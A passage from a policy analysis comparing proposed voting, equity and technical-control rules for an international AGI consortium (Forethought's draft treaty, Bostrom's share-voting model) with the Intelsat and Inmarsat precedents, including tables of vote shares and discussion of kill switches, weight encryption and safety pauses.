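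The protection might not last if the project needed more money than the sale of the 23 per cent could raise. Forethought wants to sell that equity in stages to pay for successive training runs, but the draft has no rule for raising capital once it is all sold. If the members then agreed to issue new equity and the United States did not buy its part, it would lose its majority when the new equity reached 3.8 per cent of the enlarged total. Comsat faced a similar choice under the interim agreements.

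The draft's terms are also interim. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came first. The draft does not specify the vote needed to approve those arrangements or what would happen if the talks failed. The interim majority rule would apply the whole time members were building AGI and during the first years of its use, when their decisions might matter most.

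### Two-thirds of which votes?

The allies' influence over major decisions depends on the two-thirds rule. The draft treaty makes votes proportional to equity but gives companies no votes, and it is unclear whether their equity counts when vote shares are calculated. If the project counted only equity that carried votes, the American share of the votes would be higher than 52 per cent.

Until later members joined, only the founders' 67 points of equity would carry votes. The United States would have 52 of these, or 77.6 per cent, and could pass any major decision alone. The next table assumes that non-members in good standing have no votes, except in the last row, which counts all equity whether or not its owner can vote.

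| Equity counted in the total | Points | American share (per cent) | Extra points the United States needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6 | None |
| Founders, plus 11 points bought by other countries | 78 | 66.7 | None |
| Founders, plus all 23 points bought by other countries | 90 | 57.8 | 8.0 |
| All equity | 100 | 52.0 | 14.7 |

Under the first method of counting, the United States would keep two-thirds of the votes until other countries had bought more than 11 points. If companies and individuals bought 12 or more of the 23 points, its share of the votes would never fall below two-thirds. It could then amend the treaty by itself, so the list of major decisions would not protect the other members.

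If the project counted all equity, the United States would need 14.7 percentage points from others to pass a major decision. The other founders together have 15, so at the start any one of them with an average share could block it. Forethought's summary gives the United States "52% of votes", which suggests that Forethought had this method in mind. The two methods differ so much that a real treaty would have to specify one.

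The main text of the plan solves much of this problem by also requiring at least two-thirds of the founders to agree. With nine founders, the United States would need the support of five of the other eight, whatever their equity. Any four founders could block a decision, as four Governors sometimes could after 1971. But the draft treaty omits this requirement. That may be an oversight, because Forethought introduces the draft as a more detailed version of the same plan.

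### Control of chips and model weights

Forethought's proposal adds physical and technical checks, because voting rules would matter little if the United States could take the finished system and ignore its partners. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

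The project would also encrypt the model weights and distribute parts among the founders, if technically feasible. Nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter version of the plan, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which divides a secret, such as a decryption key, into pieces so that a chosen number of them can reconstruct it but any smaller number reveals nothing. With nine pieces and a threshold of six, the United States would need five partners to recover the key.

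Such a scheme would protect stored copies of the weights better than copies in use. A data centre needs the weights to run or train the model, so the founders would eventually have to release them to computers in some country. If those computers were in the United States, the kill switches would be the allies' main remaining protection.

Intelsat's members had no such technical checks on Comsat, but they could have refused to let it use their earth stations. Forethought's checks would give the founders a comparable ability to stop the service.

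The draft treaty, however, includes only the division of computing power, not the kill switches or the encrypted weights. The division is also loosely worded, since the second half must be in "a Founding Member country or countries", which could include the United States.

### Would the United States join?

Forethought chose the 52 per cent share because it thinks the United States would not accept less. In return for sharing some control, the United States would get help with the cost, access to foreign researchers and a more secure supply of chips. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If investors had to cover that sum and non-members received their 10 per cent free, the United States would pay about $578 billion for its 52 per cent.

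Forethought doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches and offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. An ally could then reduce the project's capacity but could not shut down the American chips.

American policymakers might also prefer to focus on domestic governance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not dispute the value of diplomacy but argues that domestic governance is the best use of American effort. It predicts that private governance bodies will work across borders more easily than governments. This is a general argument against prioritizing an international project, rather than an objection to Intelsat's rules.

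Part of Forethought's answer is that the allies could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, supply China instead, or start a rival project, as European countries did with Airbus. Forethought admits that many of these threats seem unlikely now, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close and that countries without it risked losing all their power.

Recent events make the allies look weak but also give them a reason to want a treaty. *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026) describes how the American government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, for domestic cybersecurity reasons. Allies lost access, a side effect that Leicht says the government had not seriously considered. Forethought's draft would not clearly prevent this from happening again. It lists deploying a model as a major decision but not withdrawing one, so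 a simple majority could apparently cut off access.

### Other objections

One reader of Forethought's 2025 report argued that a project shared among several countries would find it hard, perhaps impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. A co-author replied that some spread could be good because it would keep power from becoming too concentrated. The project could limit the rest by admitting few members, requiring strong security from contractors and governments, and sharing only some information. Countries that joined would also have less reason to build their own frontier AI and perhaps publish it.

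Under that reply, the project would lose one of Intelsat's attractions for its partners, the free use of most inventions made under its contracts. Security would also still conflict with control, because each government needs enough access to check what the project is doing, and every additional person with access could leak its secrets. Splitting the weights helps prevent theft of the finished model, but does less to protect the research ideas behind it, which an employee could remember and take home.

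Another reader objected that the 2026 plan would create a world dictatorship by the Five Eyes, because those countries would hold 67 per cent of the votes and could pass everything themselves. The arithmetic is wrong, since the 67 per cent also includes the equity of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If the second test applied, the Five Eyes would need at least one other founder to vote with them. The complaint about countries outside the founding group is more persuasive, because the nine founders could make every major decision without them. Forethought concedes that this is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends the arrangement as possibly the only feasible way to get some international control.

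The Forethought author has also become less sure that an international project is a good idea. The author now thinks it more likely that AI systems that improve their own software will speed up progress only to a limited extent, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI do what people intend. Both changes weaken the case for a government monopoly, whatever its voting rules.

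### Votes attached to company shares

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes share-based voting without an organisation like Intelsat. One or more private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. In the version with a single American company, Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. With these numbers, which are only illustrations, an investor's voting power could differ greatly from the amount invested.

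Suppose the company issued a billion shares, all with the same right to profits.

| Class | Shares | Part of the profits (per cent) | Part of the votes (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 vote each | 900 million | 90.0 | 31.1 |
| B, 10 votes each | 99 million | 9.9 | 34.3 |
| C, 1,000 votes each | 1 million | 0.1 | 34.6 |

Anyone might be able to buy A shares. The company could reserve B and C shares for citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI, and give C shares to important founding parties. Those parties could hold over a third of the votes while providing almost none of the investment. Intelsat's 1971 rules also separated votes from investment, but mainly to reduce the largest member's influence.

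Bostrom suggests that any one foreign country and its citizens might own up to 20 per cent of the company. This limit would not necessarily keep the country's votes to 20 per cent. In this example, a country with all the B shares and 101 million A shares would own exactly 20 per cent of the company but have 37.8 per cent of the votes.

The American government would not need a majority of those votes to ban unsafe products or stop the development of more advanced models, because as host it could do so by law. It would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell, and the company might place data centres abroad to make seizure harder. Foreign investors would therefore depend more on American respect for property rights than on a voting formula.

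Bostrom considers this model more practical than one based on Intelsat, especially if AGI is near, because company law and shareholding already exist. A new international body could be slow to set up and would have no comparable record. Intelsat was set up quickly, so delay is not inevitable, but its founders did not have to persuade several competing private companies to stop their own work. Bostrom's version with many companies would avoid that problem, but the companies would still compete, so it would give up the monopoly that Forethought wants in order to slow development at dangerous moments.

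## Would votes based on use work in a frontier AI consortium?

A consortium that sold access to its own AI system could probably measure each member's use and base votes on it. But the United States would have little reason to agree, because its share of AI use appears to be much smaller than its share of AI development. The rule would also give the members that used the system most the greatest influence over safety and military questions, which Intelsat's Board hardly had to consider.

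### What would the consortium count?

Intelsat sold fairly standard products, and a telephone circuit did the same job for every member. AI use varies much more. A consortium could count users, messages, computing time, fees or tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and each measure would give different shares.

India's share, for example, depends heavily on the measure and the product. According to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*, India has 100 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT, the American company OpenAI's chatbot, or 12.5 per cent. Anthropic, a rival American company, puts India at 5.8 per cent of conversations with its assistant, Claude, in November 2025. The two products have different customers, which may explain much of the gap. The ChatGPT figure also includes people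 who pay nothing, and they would not count if use were measured by charges.

OpenAI ranks countries by messages per person. This would be a poor way to allocate votes, because a small country with high use per person would rank above a large country that used far more in total.

Token counts reflect the cost of the work more closely. Anthropic (2026) found that work conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. One conversation about building an app would therefore count as much as at least fifteen explanations. But tokens are a poor guide to value. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. Anthropic also did not adjust the counts for which model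 produced them, so a token from a small, cheap model counted the same as one from its most capable model.

A token count would also favour countries whose people use AI for harder problems. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* reports that ChatGPT users in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens (those a model produces while working towards an answer) per person as users in the lagging ones. Two countries with equal numbers of users could therefore have very different votes.

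Fees look like the best measure of use, for much the same reason that Intelsat used charges. They put different services on one scale and make cheating expensive. If the consortium counted tokens instead, a member could gain votes by having a cheap model produce useless text. Counting fees would make the member pay for every vote it gained this way.

But prices would then affect votes, as they did in Intelsat, and the members that set prices could raise them for whatever they used most. A consortium could limit this by adopting Intelsat's safeguards. Intelsat charged all members the same rates, and a body in which members had equal votes set general rules on charges.

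### Who would keep the records?

Under Article VII of the *Operating Agreement on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)*, Inmarsat got its traffic figures from Signatories and other authorised telecommunications companies, unless the Council decided otherwise. A Signatory had some reason to report honestly, because overstating its traffic would raise its charges and capital contributions, and understating it would reduce its votes.

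AI companies hold the equivalent records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of laboratories have most of the data on real use. It describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, but Anthropic collected the data for them. An auditor whose figures determined votes would need more direct access to the data.

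A consortium that sold its own model could avoid much of this problem by using its bills to measure each member's use. It could also sell capacity in each member country only through that country's Signatory, as Intelsat did, so that every charge was already assigned to a member. The disadvantage is that customers would have only one seller, as American carriers did with Comsat.

### Which country gets credit for a multinational's use?

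Anthropic assigns Claude conversations to countries by internet address, and its figures for India cover only consumer plans. That may be good enough for research, but not for allocating votes. Many businesses connect their own software directly to a model, so the address may show where a server is rather than where the user works.

Suppose a Dutch bank's office in India answers customers in Britain using a model that runs on computers in Ireland. All four countries could claim the use. Inmarsat had a similar problem with ships, and it credited half of each call to the ship's flag state and half to the country at the land end of the call, wherever the earth station was.

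The closest equivalent would credit half of the bank's fees to its home country and half to the country where its staff worked. If the bank paid $1 million, the Netherlands and India would each get credit for $500,000, and Ireland and Britain would get none. This rule is somewhat arbitrary, as Inmarsat's was.

Companies, like ships, often register in countries where they do little business. Inmarsat allowed countries with many registered ships to take a smaller investment share but didn't require it, presumably because the negotiators expected small countries to see a large investment as a burden. In an AI consortium, a small country where many multinationals were registered might want the extra votes that came with a larger share, so the consortium would probably have to make the reduction compulsory.

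### How much would the choice change the American share?

The United States accounted for 21.6 per cent of Claude use in figures Anthropic published in September 2025. Forethought would put 50 per cent of its proposed project's computing power in the United States. The next table shows what would happen if members based votes on either use or the location of computing power, and required two-thirds of the votes for a decision.

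| Basis for votes | American share (per cent) | Could the United States block a decision alone? | Extra points it would need to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of Claude, 2025 | 21.6 | No | 45.1 |
| Planned location of the project's computing power | 50.0 | Yes | 16.7 |

Neither figure measures the American share of AI as a whole. Claude is one company's product, and American businesses may account for more use than American consumers do. The 50 per cent is a design target, not an estimate of the computing power countries have today. But even if the true American share of use were 30 per cent, the United States would still lack a veto.

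Votes based on use would favour the countries that depend on the present system, while votes based on computing power would favour those best able to build the next one. The two groups overlapped more in Intelsat, because a member's use determined how much it paid for new satellites. An AI consortium would find this hard to repeat because of the amounts of money involved.

### Could the users afford their shares?

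Under Intelsat's original rules, each member would have to supply capital in proportion to its use. Madhyamam, an Indian newspaper, reports that India accounted for 7.12 per cent of Claude use in May 2026. At that share, India would owe about $71 billion of the cost of the $1 trillion training run that Forethought expects. Even Intelsat's minimum share of 0.05 per cent would cost $500 million.

The United States, with a 21.6 per cent share, would owe $216 billion, less than half what it would pay for its 52 per cent of the equity under Forethought's plan. The rule would move much of the cost from the richest large member to poorer ones. India ranks second in total Claude use but 101st among 116 countries in use per person of working age, so its large share reflects its population more than its wealth.

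Intelsat let members ask for smaller investment shares, and a consortium could too. But a member that took a smaller share also lost votes, which went to members that could afford larger shares. If many poorer countries did this, votes would depend on wealth as much as on use.

Separating votes from capital would be better. The consortium could raise most of the money from investors without votes and use fees only to divide the votes among governments. Intelsat partly separated the two, because ordinary domestic traffic increased a member's investment but not its vote. Investors would probably demand a higher return if they had no votes, and a government that put up a large part of the money would probably want votes for it.

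Another problem is that nobody can measure the use of a system before it exists. Intelsat and Inmarsat both began with negotiated shares. An AI consortium would choose its developers and decide how its first model should behave before it had any customers. It could base initial voting shares on sales of existing AI products, but members would still have to agree on which products to count.

### Would wider use shift power?

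As AI use spreads, the American share might fall as it did in Intelsat. Anthropic (2026) publishes a usage index that divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Newsbomb's *Πώς χρησιμοποιούν οι Έλληνες την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article on a Greek news site, gives an American index of 3.62. Dividing the American share of Claude use, 21.6 per cent, by 3.62 suggests that Anthropic puts the United States at about 6 per cent of the working-age population. If people everywhere used Claude equally, the American share would fall to roughly that level.

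It may not fall that far for a long time. Anthropic found no sign that countries with low use per person were catching up between August and November 2025. India's share of total use rose from 5.8 to 7.12 per cent over the next six months, but Anthropic changed how it collected data during that period, so some of the rise may not be real.

New members could have a faster effect, because only members' use would count. Suppose the eight other founders in Forethought's plan together had 20 per cent of world use. The United States, with 21.6 per cent, would then have a narrow majority, at 51.9 per cent of the founders' use. If India joined with 7.12 per cent of world use, the United States would lose that majority, as its share would fall to 44.3 per cent.

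Votes based on use could matter even if American companies still developed the technology. In Intelsat, votes spread among the members while American companies kept leading satellite construction. The Board could influence what they built because it was the customer. An AI consortium would have some of the same influence if it owned its models and could choose among several developers.

This influence would be weaker than Intelsat's, because members would depend on the developers and the host government every day. The American order in June 2026 against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, applied only to foreign nationals. According to Aishwarya Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, Anthropic could not apply the order selectively, so it shut both models down for everyone for almost three weeks.

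A government with that power could also use it to increase its own share of the votes. Suppose the United States accounted for 21.6 of every 100 units of use and cut off all foreign users for half of the year over which the consortium measured use. Foreign use would fall from 78.4 to 39.2 units, while American use stayed at 21.6. The American share would rise to 35.5 per cent, enough to block a decision that required a two-thirds majority.

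Inmarsat's limit on yearly increases would have kept an initial share of 21.6 per cent from rising above 32.4 per cent, just too little for a veto, unless the Council then allotted the member some leftover shares. An AI consortium could solve the problem more directly by leaving out, when it measures use, any period in which a government had cut off other members' access.

Foreign users also have some power without votes, because they can take their business elsewhere. During the shutdown in June, the start-up Lindy moved all of its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek. If a consortium had a monopoly on frontier AI, its users would lose much of that power and need their votes more.

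### Would the leading country accept dilution?

In 1964, the United States could trade away later votes with little loss, because everyone expected its lead in satellites to shrink. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has an incentive to keep its votes, because it can get better terms by waiting and would lose more from each vote it gave up.

Forethought argues that the benefits of AGI could be so large that even a small share would be enormously valuable. This is a good reason for allies to accept American terms, but a weaker reason for the United States to accept theirs, since a country that thinks it can get nearly all of the benefits alone will want something else in return.

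A leader might still accept dilution because it cannot be sure that its lead will grow. It could also ask for a minimum share. If the American share could never fall below 34 per cent, the United States could always block a two-thirds decision but would need allies to pass one. Other members would gain influence as their use grew, at least until the American share reached the minimum. Votes would then no longer strictly follow use, but Intelsat also departed from that rule when it capped the largest member's vote at 40 per cent.

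### Votes for the countries that supply chips

The United States depends on its allies for AI more than it did for satellites. In 1964 it needed foreign earth stations and agreement on radio frequencies, but it already had the technology. Today it relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture advanced chips and on the Dutch company ASML for chipmaking equipment. Forethought describes both companies as currently irreplaceable.

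Votes based on use would give countries no credit for supplying equipment the project needs. OpenAI lists the Netherlands among the countries where the largest proportion of people use ChatGPT, but the country is too small to have a large share of total use. A use-based formula would give the Netherlands only a few votes, although the country could delay the project by refusing to export ASML's chipmaking machines.

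The members could negotiate extra votes for supplier countries or secure their cooperation in other ways. Forethought suggests that governments promise in advance to buy large numbers of chips, which would make it less risky for TSMC and other companies to build more capacity. In return, suppliers might promise the consortium the first deliveries or agree to sell their most advanced chips only to it.

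Supplier countries would have good reason to insist on permanent votes instead. They could lose bargaining power if the United States built its own chip industry or acquired enough chips to develop AGI. Europe's earth stations, by contrast, stayed necessary for as long as Americans wanted to call Europe by satellite. If the Dutch government accepted yearly recalculation, it could have no votes within a few years and nothing the United States needed. Forethought points out that negotiations could also be slower than Intelsat's because the United States and its allies would be on more equal terms.

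### Could AI companies be Signatories?

Intelsat let a government designate a private company to invest and vote, so a government in an AI consortium could in principle designate an AI company. Most countries had an obvious choice for Intelsat because a single organisation handled their international calls. The United States has several competing AI companies, but Intelsat allowed only one Signatory per country. If the US government chose OpenAI, the company would vote on contracts that Anthropic and Google also wanted, and it might learn about their technical plans. Comsat had similar conflicts of interest, but it did not compete with the companies that built the satellites.

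Congress addressed a similar problem in 1962, when it designed Comsat so that no single carrier could take it over. An equivalent AI corporation could represent the United States without giving the country's vote to a single laboratory.

But AI companies would give up more than the carriers did. AT&T had experimental satellites and plans for a commercial system, but no commercial satellite business to lose. AI companies own the leading models, and private owners hold almost all the specialised chips. Under Forethought's plan, the companies would have to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. Forethought hopes to make up for this by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies could otherwise afford. The chosen contractor might find this attractive, but its rivals would have to settle for other contracts or equity.

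Forethought would let companies hold equity but not vote, partly to make the project more acceptable to governments. Its draft treaty invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members, though another clause lets companies in general buy equity. Aishwarya Lakshmi T puts Anthropic's value at $965 billion in August 2026. At that value, Anthropic, one of three companies that Forethought names as possible developers, would have been slightly too small to become a member.

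A government and its chosen company might also disagree about how to vote on the most important questions. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over whether the government could use Claude for surveillance and weapons. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. If Anthropic had been the American Signatory, either side might have claimed to represent the United States in a vote on military use.

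Under the treaty, the government could simply have replaced its Signatory, for any reason. But the new Signatory would not automatically get the old one's researchers, chips or models, so in practice a government might be reluctant to dismiss the only company that could do the work.

The simplest solution is for governments to be their own Signatories and hire companies as contractors. The consortium, not the contractors, would own the models, as Forethought proposes. This would separate voting rights from the technical work, but governments would need experts who could judge what the companies told them. Forethought notes that governments have much less experience with AI than they had with telecommunications in the 1960s, so they would have to hire these experts quickly.

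### Should the largest customers decide on safety?

Intelsat's weighted votes suited decisions such as which satellite to buy, because a bad choice cost the members money and the largest investors lost the most. But a dangerous AI system could harm people in countries that owned no shares in the consortium and hardly used the system.

The largest members would also lose the most money from a safety pause. Suppose a consortium that earned $100 billion a year considered a three-month pause that would stop all of its income. A member with 20 per cent of the shares would lose $5 billion, and one with 0.1 per cent would lose $25 million. The larger shareholder would have 200 times as many votes and lose 200 times as much income. But a pandemic caused by the consortium's model would endanger people in both countries, and the risk of death would not be 200 times as high in the larger shareholder's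 country.

One argument for weighted voting is that the largest investors would also pay the most for accidents. Inmarsat's Signatories had to cover uninsured claims in proportion to their investment shares. A similar rule in an AI consortium would give large members a strong reason to avoid accidents they could pay compensation for. It would do much less to prevent a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, or one after which no courts remained to hear the claims.

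Military use would also be harder for an AI consortium to handle than it was for Intelsat, which could leave it largely to members because armed forces built their own satellites for classified work. Forethought expects AGI to be useful for intelligence, strategy, cyber operations, drones and weapons research, so the same model could serve both businesses and armies. If the consortium let each member train its own military model, it would lose its monopoly on frontier AI. Otherwise, the members would have to decide together how any of their armed forces could use AI.

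Neither share-based formula in the earlier table would settle this well. With 21.6 per cent of the votes, the United States could be outvoted on what its armed forces were allowed to do. With half, it could block any restriction that needed a two-thirds majority. The members might do better to agree on a few absolute prohibitions in the treaty and let each government decide the rest for its own forces.

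Forethought suggests that AI might be able to check that nobody used the consortium's models for military purposes, but considers this far from certain. Limiting full technical access to a few close allies would make military technology easier to share, but most users would then have to trust a small group of governments.

### Would equal votes help?

A consortium could leave budgets, prices and contracts to a board with weighted votes, and safety decisions to an assembly in which each government had one vote. But copying Intelsat's Assembly of Parties exactly would change little, because that body could only advise on most matters. A safety assembly would need binding authority over a few decisions, such as whether to train or deploy a more capable model.

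The wording of the question would matter as much as the number of votes. Suppose nine governments had one vote each and decisions required six:

- If training continued until six governments voted to stop it, any four could keep it going.
- If training stopped at each stage until six governments voted to continue, any four could stop it.

The second rule is safer if the main danger is going ahead too soon, but it also lets four governments hold up the project until the others give them something unrelated, such as a larger share of the profits. A time limit would reduce their leverage. For example, four governments could stop training for three months, after which it could resume unless six voted to extend the pause. Forethought thinks even a few months' pause at a critical stage would be very valuable.

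Equal votes have disadvantages of their own. New Zealand would have the same vote as the United States, although it would supply little of the money or technology. Nine equal votes would also give no representation to the billions of people whose governments did not belong. More members would make the assembly more representative, but the United States would then be less likely to accept its decisions.

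The satellite organisations eventually put some public duties under the supervision of states instead of investors, but ITSO depended for years on money from the company it was supposed to supervise. An AI safety assembly would be in a stronger position if it had its own inspectors and a budget that neither the developers nor the weighted board could cut.
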